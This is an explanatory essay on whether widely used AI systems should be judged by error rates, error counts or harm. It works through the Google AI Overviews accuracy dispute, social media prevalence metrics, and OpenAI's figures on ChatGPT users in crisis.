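# Error rates and error counts in judging the risk of mass-deployed AI

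## Error rates, error counts and the dispute over Google's AI Overviews

An AI system's error rate is the number of errors per stated unit of use, such as an answer, a conversation or a mile. Its error count is the total number of errors in a stated period, whatever the amount of use. A low error rate usually means few errors in a product with a few thousand users, but in a product with hundreds of millions of users it can still mean wrong answers for millions of people. Journalists, companies and regulators disagree about which figure to use when judging widely used systems, and some people would rather weigh each error by the harm it could do.

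In April 2026 the disagreement arose over Google Search. For many searches, Google places an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results. The feature dates from 2024, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of its medical answers, puts its audience at 2.5 billion people a month. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often these answers are wrong. According to the newspaper's article, reproduced in The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and the same number in February 2026. It found that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The newspaper applied the remaining 9% to the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles in a year and estimated that the feature gives "tens of millions" of wrong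 answers an hour.

So one experiment produced two summaries, nine answers in ten right and tens of millions wrong every hour, and later headlines used both.

### How Oumi ran the test

The searches came from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the questions as short, each with a single indisputable answer. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on a related benchmark, says SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so Oumi searched Google for all of them in each round.

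According to Oumi's published account, a program opened a browser, ran each query, expanded the Overview, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. It also collected the passages on other websites that the Overview cited. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared the Overview with the benchmark's answer, and HallOumi++, an unreleased Oumi model, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in the Overview. If a search returned no Overview, the program retried several times, a minute apart. Oumi left out Overviews whose cited passages it could not locate. The 91% is therefore a share of the Overviews that Oumi managed to assess, and does not measure how often Overviews appear.

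Google did worse on the second check than on the first. Among correct answers, the share whose linked sources did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. The article calls such answers "ungrounded". An ungrounded answer may be true, but a reader cannot confirm it from the linked pages. Oumi found that only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi sells tools for building this kind of checking model and advertises them in its account, which is a reason to look closely at how it defined its terms.

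Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. The Overview cited a Facebook page that did not mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview linked to the right website, which lists Ma, but reported no record of his induction.

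### Google's reply

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA itself contained incorrect information, and that it "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

Published research supports the complaint about incorrect information, although the research is Google's. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, report noisy and incorrect labels, topical biases and redundant questions in the original benchmark, and offer a cleaned set of 1,000 prompts. If the benchmark's answer is wrong, a correct Overview counts as an error. Oumi answers that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. That is a fair defence of the broad result, but three points are a third of a 9% error rate, so a difference of that size could change the count of "tens of millions" of wrong answers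 by a third. The comparison also concerns Gemini models in general, and Oumi did not rerun its test of Overviews on the cleaned set.

Google has the stronger case on whether the test questions resemble what people search for. Wei and colleagues made their questions hard by collecting them adversarially against GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that a question got into the set only if at least one AI model had failed it, and that OpenAI designed the set for models without internet access. Some questions are about subjects few people search for, such as hall-of-fame inductions. The error rate on these questions is probably higher than the rate on ordinary ones.

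Oumi's grading was also biased toward undercounting errors, because Oumi marked an Overview as correct if it answered the question asked, whatever else it contained. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave the right age at death for a man named Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, Oumi marked that Overview as correct.

Google's reply did not settle how often Overviews are wrong on people's actual searches. In the company's own tests, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google said that Overviews do better because they draw on search results, but the article in The Star reports no company figure for Overviews. Google used much the same argument in July 2026 against a child-safety report from Common Sense Media, a non-profit group. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are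 unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the group's queries "don't reflect how people use Search". Outside testers cannot fully answer this objection, because only Google has the complete record of what people search for.

### From a rate to a count

An error rate is the number of errors divided by exposure, the amount of use in which an error could occur, so multiplying the rate by exposure gives the error count. Most of the problems with the Times figure are in the exposure, which received much less attention than the benchmark did.

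*AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) gives the figure of "more than 5 trillion searches" a year, from internal Google data of January 2025. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. Nine per cent of that is about 51 million an hour, which fits the newspaper's "tens of millions".

This calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview, but many do not. A search for a football club's name, for example, usually returns a list of links and a score. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis entered 55,393 trending queries into Google and received an Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. At that rate, 571 million searches an hour would produce about 78 million Overviews, and a 9% error rate would mean about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

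Other publications made different assumptions. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and got 57 million errors an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion a year, which equals 9% of half of 5 trillion.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Error rate | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
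| All (TechSpot) | 10% | 57 million |
| All | 9% | 51 million |
| Half (matches the total in Chandler) | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% (share from Xu and colleagues) | 9% | 7 million |

The count in the top row is eight times the count in the bottom row, almost entirely because of the difference in exposure. Mixing time periods also causes confusion. Search Engine Land reports millions of inaccurate answers a day in its subheading and tens of millions an hour in the text below it. A rate of 51 million an hour is about 1.2 billion a day.

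The 7 million and 51 million figures are both estimates, so the lower one can't be taken as the true figure and the higher one as an exaggeration. Both use an error rate from questions that OpenAI selected for difficulty. The lower figure also multiplies that rate by a share from a quite different set of queries, those trending in the United States during six weeks of spring 2026, just over half of which concerned sport.

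The mismatch matters because whether an Overview appears depends heavily on how the query is worded. Xu and colleagues got one for 64.7% of queries in question form and 9.5% of the rest. For queries beginning with "how", the rate was 84.3%. Every item in SimpleQA is a question, but only about 8% of the trending queries were. If a quarter of all Google searches were questions (an illustrative share), the 64.7% and 9.5% rates would put an Overview on about 23% of searches, and the hourly count would be 12 million instead of 7 million. If all searches were questions, it would be 33 million.

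Multiplying two averages also assumes that the test's error rate applies to the Overviews people actually see. Google says it shows an Overview only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". If that filter works even moderately well, a program that retries until an Overview appears may collect some that an ordinary user would not have seen.

The figure of five trillion searches is too low for late 2026, and the 9% error rate comes from a version of AI Overviews that Google has since changed. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported record use of Search during the football World Cup and said that Google had combined Overviews with AI Mode, its conversational search, in a single product. In October, the company said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*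 (2026).

No realistic correction to the benchmark would make the number of wrong answers small, because Google shows so many Overviews. Even if the error rate on everyday Overviews were only 1%, a ninth of Oumi's figure, the cautious estimate that 13.7% of searches show an Overview would still imply close to 800,000 wrong answers an hour, or about 19 million a day.

### What the Washington University study measured

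Xu and colleagues studied more than how often Overviews appear, and their work is the better guide to what Overviews contain for popular queries. For 40 days, from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their program collected trending queries in 19 categories from Google Trends. It entered each query into Google from a server in Virginia, using a new browser profile each time so that search history could not affect the result. It saved each Overview and the text of the pages it cited.

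Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, then broke each Overview into single factual claims, about 13 on average, and compared each of the 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, either directly or in looser terms. They contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on another 1.4%, for a total of 4.1%. The retrieved text did not address the remaining 7.0%.

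A contradicted claim may differ from its source only in a small detail. One Overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while the cited source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another claim, that Coachella festival tickets were on sale through a company called AXS, was classed as unaddressed because none of the cited pages mentioned it, but it may well be true. The 11.0% total measures agreement with the cited pages, which does not establish whether a claim is true, because the pages can omit facts or be wrong.

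The researchers had two annotators review 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each of five labels. After settling their differences, the annotators agreed with 98 and found the model too lenient in the other two. The model was less reliable at extracting claims. It missed about one fact in six, though it very rarely recorded a faulty claim.

Two known problems inflate the 11.0% figure. The program did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so it could find no support there. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cites such a site were sound, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. The other problem was live information. An Overview might give the correct temperature at noon, but the temperature could change before the program fetched the weather page. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather queries, the apparent support rate was only 48%. Without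 the live queries in three other categories, every category except climate had a support rate between 85.9% and 94.8%. Health had the highest rate, but it was based on only 74 Overviews.

Oumi found that the sources did not support 33% of claims, three times the share in Xu and colleagues' Washington University study. Different queries explain some of the gap, and different standards for what counted as support very likely explain some too. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that the Overview cited, and concedes that Google's system may have used other text on the same pages. Xu and colleagues searched the whole page, so a claim whose evidence appeared outside the cited passage could fail Oumi's test and pass theirs. Oumi's test is more realistic for a reader trying to verify an answer quickly, but Xu and colleagues' is a better test of whether the system made something up.

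### Choosing the unit

Each study's data can yield a high or a low error rate, depending on the denominator and on what counts as a failure.

| Unit | What counts as a failure | Share failing | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wrong on the question asked | 9% | Oumi, February 2026 |
| Answer | Wrong, or not fully supported by its sources | 61% | Oumi, February 2026 |
| Claim | Not supported by the cited passages | 33% | Oumi, February 2026 |
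| Answer | At least one claim not supported by the cited pages | 58% | Xu and colleagues |
| Claim | Not supported by the cited pages | 11.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Claim | Contradicted, or sources in conflict | 4.1% | Xu and colleagues |

None of these rows is the "real" error rate. A defender of Google could accurately cite a published result of 4.1% and a critic one of 61%, though the critic would be counting many correct answers as failures.

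The error count also depends on whether the unit is an Overview or a claim. At the cautious estimate of 78 million Overviews an hour, with 13 claims in each, the 4.1% rate gives about 42 million contradicted or conflicting claims an hour. That is close to the newspaper's original figure, even though it is based on the low exposure estimate and a low error rate.

The error rate of a chatbot such as ChatGPT depends on whether it is measured per answer, per conversation or per user. A conversation can include dozens of answers, so the share of conversations with an error is higher than the share of answers that are wrong, and the share of users who get a wrong answer in a year is higher still. If 1% of answers are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 10% of ten-answer conversations contain an error, and about 95% of people who receive 300 answers in a year get at least one wrong one.

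For driverless cars, such as those of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, the usual unit is the mile, because trips vary in length and longer ones offer more chances for a crash. The choice of unit still affects how a passenger interprets the figure. A hypothetical rate of one crash per million miles equals one per 200,000 trips if the average trip is five miles. At that rate, someone who rides 1,000 miles a year has about a one in 1,000 chance of being in a crash that year.

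The appropriate unit depends on the decision. An engineer comparing two versions of a model wants errors per claim or per answer. For a parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot, the chance that something goes wrong over months of use is more useful. A health authority planning for the consequences needs the number of people affected. Mistakes arise when someone reads a figure in one unit as if it were in another, for example by treating "91% of answers correct" as "91% of statements true".

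### Three formulas

Three short formulas cover most of the arithmetic in disputes of this kind.

The **expected count** of errors is N × p, where N is the exposure and p is the error rate. A system that gives one million answers with an error rate of 0.1% will produce about 1,000 wrong ones. The formula holds whether or not the errors are independent, as long as N and p refer to the same unit and the same kind of use. The count can stay steady or rise even as the error rate falls. In Oumi's figures, the error rate on SimpleQA questions fell from 15% to 9% in four months. If the number of Overviews had grown by two thirds over those months, and the same rates held for all of them, the number of wrong answers would not have changed.

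If each use has a chance p of failing, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Someone who reads ten Overviews, each with a 9% chance of being wrong, has a 61% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

This formula holds only if errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. In the Washington University data, 11% of claims were unsupported and Overviews had about 13 claims each, so the formula predicts that 78% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues found 58%. Differences in length explain part of the gap, but some Overviews also seem to be bad throughout, while many have no unsupported claims. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. If errors cluster in certain topics, someone who keeps asking about those topics will see far more of them than the formula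 predicts, and most other users will see fewer.

Under the **rule of three**, if n independent tests produce no failures, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This limit is the error rate p at which n tests would all pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

People at Oumi tested its checking model by reviewing the model's output on 25 accurate Overviews, and they found no false positives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 12%. However, Oumi was probably counting claims rather than Overviews, because it also reports false negatives of about 3%, and one Overview out of 25 would already be 4%. At 13 claims per Overview, the sample would contain 325 claims and the upper limit would fall to about 1%, though claims from the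 same Overview are not fully independent tests.

The rule requires many tests when failures are rare and the system is used very heavily. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. At 5 trillion uses a year, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 5 million failures.

### Which figure should guide judgement

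Some people judge an AI system by its error rate, arguing that only a rate allows a fair comparison with other systems or with whatever people would use instead, since the number of errors rises whenever a product becomes popular. Those who look to the number of people affected reply that a wrong answer harms a particular person, who is no better off because millions of others got a right one, and that a company operating at this scale is responsible for the total. Others hold that neither figure means much until each error is weighted by the harm it could do, so that a wrong dose of a medicine counts far more than the wrong opening year for a museum.

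## The case for judging AI by its error rate

People who prefer the error rate argue that an error count depends on both how well a system works and how much people use it. Someone who hears that a chatbot gave 100,000 wrong answers last month cannot tell whether it is a good chatbot with many users or a poor one with few. Dividing the count by the amount of use allows comparisons between systems, versions of one system, or years. Waymo reports crashes per mile for the same reason.

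### An example with two systems

Suppose System A answers 1 million queries a month and gets 10% of them wrong, while System B answers 100 million and gets 1% wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a month | 1 million | 100 million |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Error count | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Errors if it handled all 101 million queries | 10.1 million | 1.01 million |

A ranking by count puts A first, with a tenth as many errors as B. But if B's users moved to A, the errors on their queries would rise from 1 million to 10 million a month. If A's users moved to B instead, total errors across both groups would fall from 1.1 million to 1.01 million a month, even though B's count would rise by 10,000.

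A legal limit on the number of errors would therefore penalise people for adopting the better system. With a limit of 1 million a month, B could not take on any of A's users. Its owner could comply by turning customers away, and some of them would go to A. The owner could also comply by splitting B into ten products under ten names, each with 100,000 errors, without preventing any errors. A's owner could let use grow tenfold before having to fix anything. A limit on the rate of, say, 2% would instead put pressure on A's owner to improve it.

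The example holds only if both systems receive similar queries. If A's users ask about drug interactions and B's mostly ask about football scores, B might do no better than A on A's questions. The example also assumes that everybody will use one system or the other. Comparing rates is a sound way to choose between A and B, but it does not settle whether a million wrong answers a month is acceptable.

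### How social media companies came to publish rates

Facebook and YouTube had to choose between rates and counts before AI companies did, and their measurement problem was much the same. Their figures cover rule-breaking posts and videos that users uploaded and the company failed to block, whereas a wrong AI answer comes from the company's own system.

Facebook published its first figures of this kind in May 2018. In *Hard Questions*, Schultz (2018), who led the company's data analytics, gave its formula for harm as the number of views of rule-breaking content multiplied by the impact of each view. Schultz conceded that Facebook could not put numbers on impact because it had no way to compare the severity of, for example, terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse. For each category, the company instead published a rate called prevalence, which is the number of views of rule-breaking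 content divided by the number of all content views.

Meta's *Prevalence* describes the current method, in which staff sample views, label the content in each as violating or not, and calculate the share that violates. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. For some categories, staff sample more heavily where violations are more likely, which reduces the uncertainty. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta publishes a 95% confidence interval, such as 18 to 20 violating views per 10,000. For very rare material, the sample contains too few violations for an estimate, so Meta gives only an upper limit. By the rule of three, a limit of 0.04% would take about 7,500 randomly sampled views with no violations.

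In 2021 YouTube, which Google owns, began publishing a similar metric, the violative view rate, which it had tracked internally since 2017. Reviewers check the videos in a sample of views, and the rate is the share of those views that went to videos they judged to break the rules, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Google's *Transparency Report* gives 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024.

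Both companies also publish the number of items they remove, but they argued that these totals are a poor guide to harm. Facebook (2019) reasoned that content does harm by being seen, and that some posts reach huge audiences while others reach nobody. Schultz similarly rejected measuring harm by how long a post stays online, arguing that a post seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in thirty minutes.

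Removal totals are also hard to interpret, because they can rise when a company gets better at catching offenders or when more offenders arrive. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) said it had acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Meta's estimate of the share of accounts that were fake also rose, from 4% to 5%, so the higher removal total was not a sign that Facebook was getting cleaner.

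Facebook relied on prevalence most heavily in 2021, when journalists used leaked internal documents to argue that it removed little of the hate speech on the platform. Rosen (2021), the company's vice-president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that hate speech made up only 0.05% of views. Rosen pointed out that Facebook also limits the reach of posts it suspects but is not sure enough to delete, and that a removal total doesn't count these posts. Facebook's systems also found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Rosen played down this more flattering figure, which leaves out hate speech the company never found.

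Outside reviewers mostly approved of the method. An advisory group, in Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), called the metrics reasonable, likened prevalence to the way police forces measure crime, and asked for further metrics. The accounting firm EY judged Meta's figures for late 2021 fairly stated, according to the company's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review Google paid for, Barnett (2021) found YouTube's approach "thoroughly sensible". EY and Barnett checked whether the companies had measured what they set out to measure, a narrower question than whether they had chosen the right thing to measure.

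Meta still publishes prevalence in 2026, though this year it moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports to match the timetable of EU rules. Its *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) announces the latest set. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter, and violent or graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. Google's log of revisions to YouTube's report, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, has an entry for December 2025, so the report was appearing then, but the entry does not show whether it has continued in 2026.

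### What the critics replied

In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's "narrow definition of prevalence" left out most of what distresses its users. Bejar had run Facebook's user-safety group until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, which Meta also owns. In internal surveys, 51% of Instagram users reported a bad experience in the past week. Of the users who had a bad experience, 1% reported the content to Instagram, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down, or one removal for every 5,000 people with a bad experience.

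Well over 90% of the problems that users reported during Bejar's first period at the company did not technically violate its policies, so a metric based on violations would have missed them. Among Instagram users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Meta leaves private conversations out of its prevalence sample, so it would not count advances made there either.

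Surveys have weaknesses too. Instagram's researchers first put the figure for unwanted advances at 24.4% and later revised it to 13%. Each respondent also decides what counts as unwanted. Still, a teenager can judge better than a policy reviewer whether a message was unwanted.

According to Social Media Today, US states suing Meta contrasted its published rate for hate speech, 10 or 11 views in every 10,000, with an internal survey in which 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The states treated the difference as evidence that Meta had misled the public.

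But the two figures are compatible. At 10 or 11 bad views per 10,000, someone who views 200 posts has an 18% to 20% chance of seeing at least one bad post, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. The change of unit from views to users could account for most of the apparent contradiction. That does not clear Meta of the charge, since a parent who reads "0.1%" will probably not work out that one user in five could be affected.

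No court has decided whether the metric was deceptive. MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025) quotes the states as accusing Meta of promoting one metric "while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) let the case go to trial in June but made no finding about specific statements, because neither side had identified them all. Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion in August, a week into the trial, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

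### Who chooses the denominator

A company that publishes an error rate usually chooses the denominator and holds the data, and the choice of denominator can greatly change the rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten of the posts Meta removed had broken no rule, and that these mistaken removals amounted to fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The first figure is useful to someone whose post has been removed, and the second to someone deciding whether to post. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* put the lower figure in its headline.

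To its credit, Meta published both rates. Although it has argued for rates longer than any other company, it has also begun to report the number of mistakes as a separate metric, which it treats as a necessary supplement. Meta's *False Positive Volume* acknowledges that this number will rise with the amount of enforcement even if accuracy stays the same.

### Averages and dilution

An overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one category is high. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so it measures accuracy separately for each. Suppose that it removed 300 million pieces of spam, 5% of them by mistake, and 10 million posts for violence, 40% of them by mistake. The overall error rate would be only about 6%.

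An average can also hide a much higher failure rate among the users most at risk. If 2% of a chatbot's users are in crisis and the chatbot fails 10% of them, but fails only 0.5% of everyone else, its overall failure rate is 0.69%. OpenAI has called crisis conversations extremely rare. That may be true across ChatGPT as a whole, but it does not show how well ChatGPT handles them.

Defenders of rates can answer that the problem is publishing only a single overall rate. A single count has the same problem, since readers cannot tell from a total of 590,000 errors who received them. Publishing separate figures for each topic and group would fix both.

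Dilution is harder to deal with, because a company can lower its error rate without improving anything. A chatbot that answers 10 million medical questions a month with a 5% error rate and 90 million casual ones with a 0.1% error rate makes 590,000 errors, or 0.59%. If people then ask it another 100 million casual questions a month, the rate drops to about 0.35%, although the medical answers are as bad as before and the total number of errors has risen to 690,000. An analyst can correct for this by calculating each year's rate with the same mix of topics, which keeps the rate in this example at 0.59%. But this requires an error rate for each topic, which outsiders rarely have.

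### Comparing one year with another

The midpoint of YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, fell almost eightfold between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. Total views would have had to grow about eightfold for people to see as many rule-breaking videos as before. Even then, a supporter of rates would rightly say that YouTube had improved, because the average view had become much safer. But a regulator who wants to know how much harm is occurring also needs the number of views.

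Error rates can also be compared over time only if the definitions and graders stay the same, and on the platforms they have changed. When YouTube launched its metric, the NZ Herald noted that the data rested on the company's own rulings, so the rate could fall simply because YouTube judged fewer videos to be in breach. The rate can also rise because YouTube judges more videos to be in breach, as it did slightly in 2025 when YouTube tightened its gambling policy.

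Meta's reported share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. The company also said in March that it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence, which changes the grader again.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the most difficult case. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described prevalence as largely unchanged "for most problem areas" after the company relaxed its enforcement that January. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of spin, because violent content had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%, an increase of only a few hundredths of a percentage point but roughly 40% in relative terms. By the second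 quarter of 2026 the figure was about three times its level at the end of 2024. Meta's explanations over that period have included more sharing of such content, its efforts to reduce mistaken removals, changes in how reviewers label samples, and events in the news. The published rates do not show how much each contributed.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If 0.05% of answers are harmful and graders wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 0.15%, three times the true rate. A company could then appear to cut harm by two thirds just by hiring more careful graders.

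### What a rate must disclose

Readers can use a published error rate only if they know its unit (answers, claims, conversations or users) and what counted as a failure. The publisher should also explain how it drew the sample, how large the sample was, what period and kinds of use it covered, and what it left out, as Meta does with private messages.

Readers need to know who graded the sample, under which rules, and how often the graders were wrong on cases with a known answer. When the graders or the rules change, the publisher should grade one sample both the old way and the new way, so that readers can separate a change in the system from a change in the measurement. The publisher should also break the rate down by topic and user group, with a margin of error for each. Bejar asked for a figure of this kind when he proposed that companies report each quarter, perhaps on their earnings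 calls, the percentage of teenagers who had experienced unwanted sexual advances. The publisher should disclose total exposure too, because people outside the company need it to turn the rate into a count.

Google could meet this standard for AI Overviews by drawing a random sample of the Overviews people actually saw, much as YouTube samples views, and giving it to outside graders. The sample would come from real searches, which Google said Oumi's test questions did not resemble.

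## The case for judging AI by the number of people affected

An error rate describes the average use, but supporters of the error count care most about the people the product served worse than average. If a chatbot with 800 million users gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000, it has endangered 8,000 people. Each of them is as badly off as if the company had only 8,000 customers and had failed them all.

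Supporters of counts argue that the total number of people affected matters because somebody has to deal with every case. Hospitals and crisis lines, for example, can't plan their staffing from a percentage alone. Supporters can still concede that a count is a poor way to decide which of two systems is better built, because it rises with adoption.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT is trained to suggest a helpline when a user expresses suicidal intent, using 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Suppose 1.2 million users receive that suggestion in a week and 1% of them call. The helplines would get 12,000 calls. At 20 minutes per call, they would need 100 full-time counsellors. The calls would come even if every reply from ChatGPT were perfect. If the number of users doubled and nothing else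 changed, the helplines would need 200 counsellors.

The work of courts also grows with the number of cases, however small a share of users they represent, because each case needs its own evidence about one person's life. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

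### Many people at a small risk

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the best-known argument for this way of thinking in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers over 40 are much more likely to have a child with the condition, but they accounted for only about 13% of cases. Mothers under 30 accounted for about half, because they had most of the babies.

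The same can happen with a chatbot. The risks in this example are invented.

| Group | Users | Risk of serious harm in a year | Cases in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 799 million | 1 in 200,000 | 3,995 |

A person in the first group faces 200 times the risk of a person in the second, but the second group has four times as many cases. A safeguard that identified and fully protected every high-risk user would prevent 1,000 cases, a fifth of the total. A change to the model that cut everyone's risk by 30% would prevent about 1,500.

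Rose also described a drawback, the "prevention paradox," in which a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions are an example. Most people who see one would have been fine without it, and some will find it annoying.

Rose's argument depends on how large the risk is for users outside the high-risk group. In the example, if that risk were below about 1 in 800,000, most cases would be in the high-risk group, and it would make sense to concentrate on finding those users. The argument shows that a very low risk per user can still mean a large amount of harm, most of it to people nobody would have identified as vulnerable. Nobody has measured these risks for chatbots, so it is not known whether they fit that pattern.

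### OpenAI's figures for users in crisis

The most widely quoted counts in this debate are based on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company estimated the percentages of users and messages that showed signs of three conditions, but gave no counts. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, calculated the number of users in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* by multiplying the user percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

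| Condition | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week, as Newton calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the second row, the share of users covers only conversations with explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Adding up the rows to get nearly 3 million people would count some people twice, because one person can show signs of more than one condition.

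The message percentages are smaller than the user percentages, but they apply to a much larger total. OpenAI's researchers estimated that ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, 0.05% is about 9 million messages a week with some sign of suicidal thoughts or intent.

The weekly figure is consistent with a yearly total anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people were in crisis every week, to about 62 million, if entirely different people were in crisis each week. OpenAI has not published the information needed to narrow that range.

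The same data fit both OpenAI's description of these conversations as "extremely rare" and that of Newton, whose partner works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, who called the numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Large numbers can alarm readers whatever the underlying risk, but Newton's main complaint was about evidence. OpenAI had changed the model, and Newton wanted it to publish new data within six months or a year to show whether the changes had reduced the harms it was tracking. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, similarly objected in The New York Times that week that the company had given no figures for earlier months, so outsiders could not tell whether things were getting better. He asked it to report regularly.

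OpenAI's later publications did not meet these requests. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new percentages. If the old percentages still held, the numbers would have risen to about 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with possible suicidal planning. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting level, so the improvement could have been from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

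New percentages would also need careful reading. The share of users who mention suicidal plans could stay the same even if ChatGPT's replies improved greatly, and it could rise if people came to trust ChatGPT with subjects they had kept to themselves. A fall in the share who show emotional attachment to ChatGPT would be better evidence of improvement, because the product's own behaviour can encourage that attachment.

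### People in distress and failures of the model

The 1.2 million figure counts people in distress, including both those who got a helpful reply and any who got a dangerous one. OpenAI's 0.15% is a prevalence in the medical sense, the share of users who show a condition. But Facebook's prevalence figures measured what its own systems had missed, so a higher prevalence meant more failures.

OpenAI also reported that, in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. Because the test used difficult conversations, the remaining 9% can't simply be applied to the 1.2 million people to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal users a week.

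That calculation is wrong, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were highly likely to produce bad replies. The company warns that error rates on its tests are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. Choosing conversations this way makes the test useful to engineers, because a test on which every model scored 99.9% would not help them find faults.

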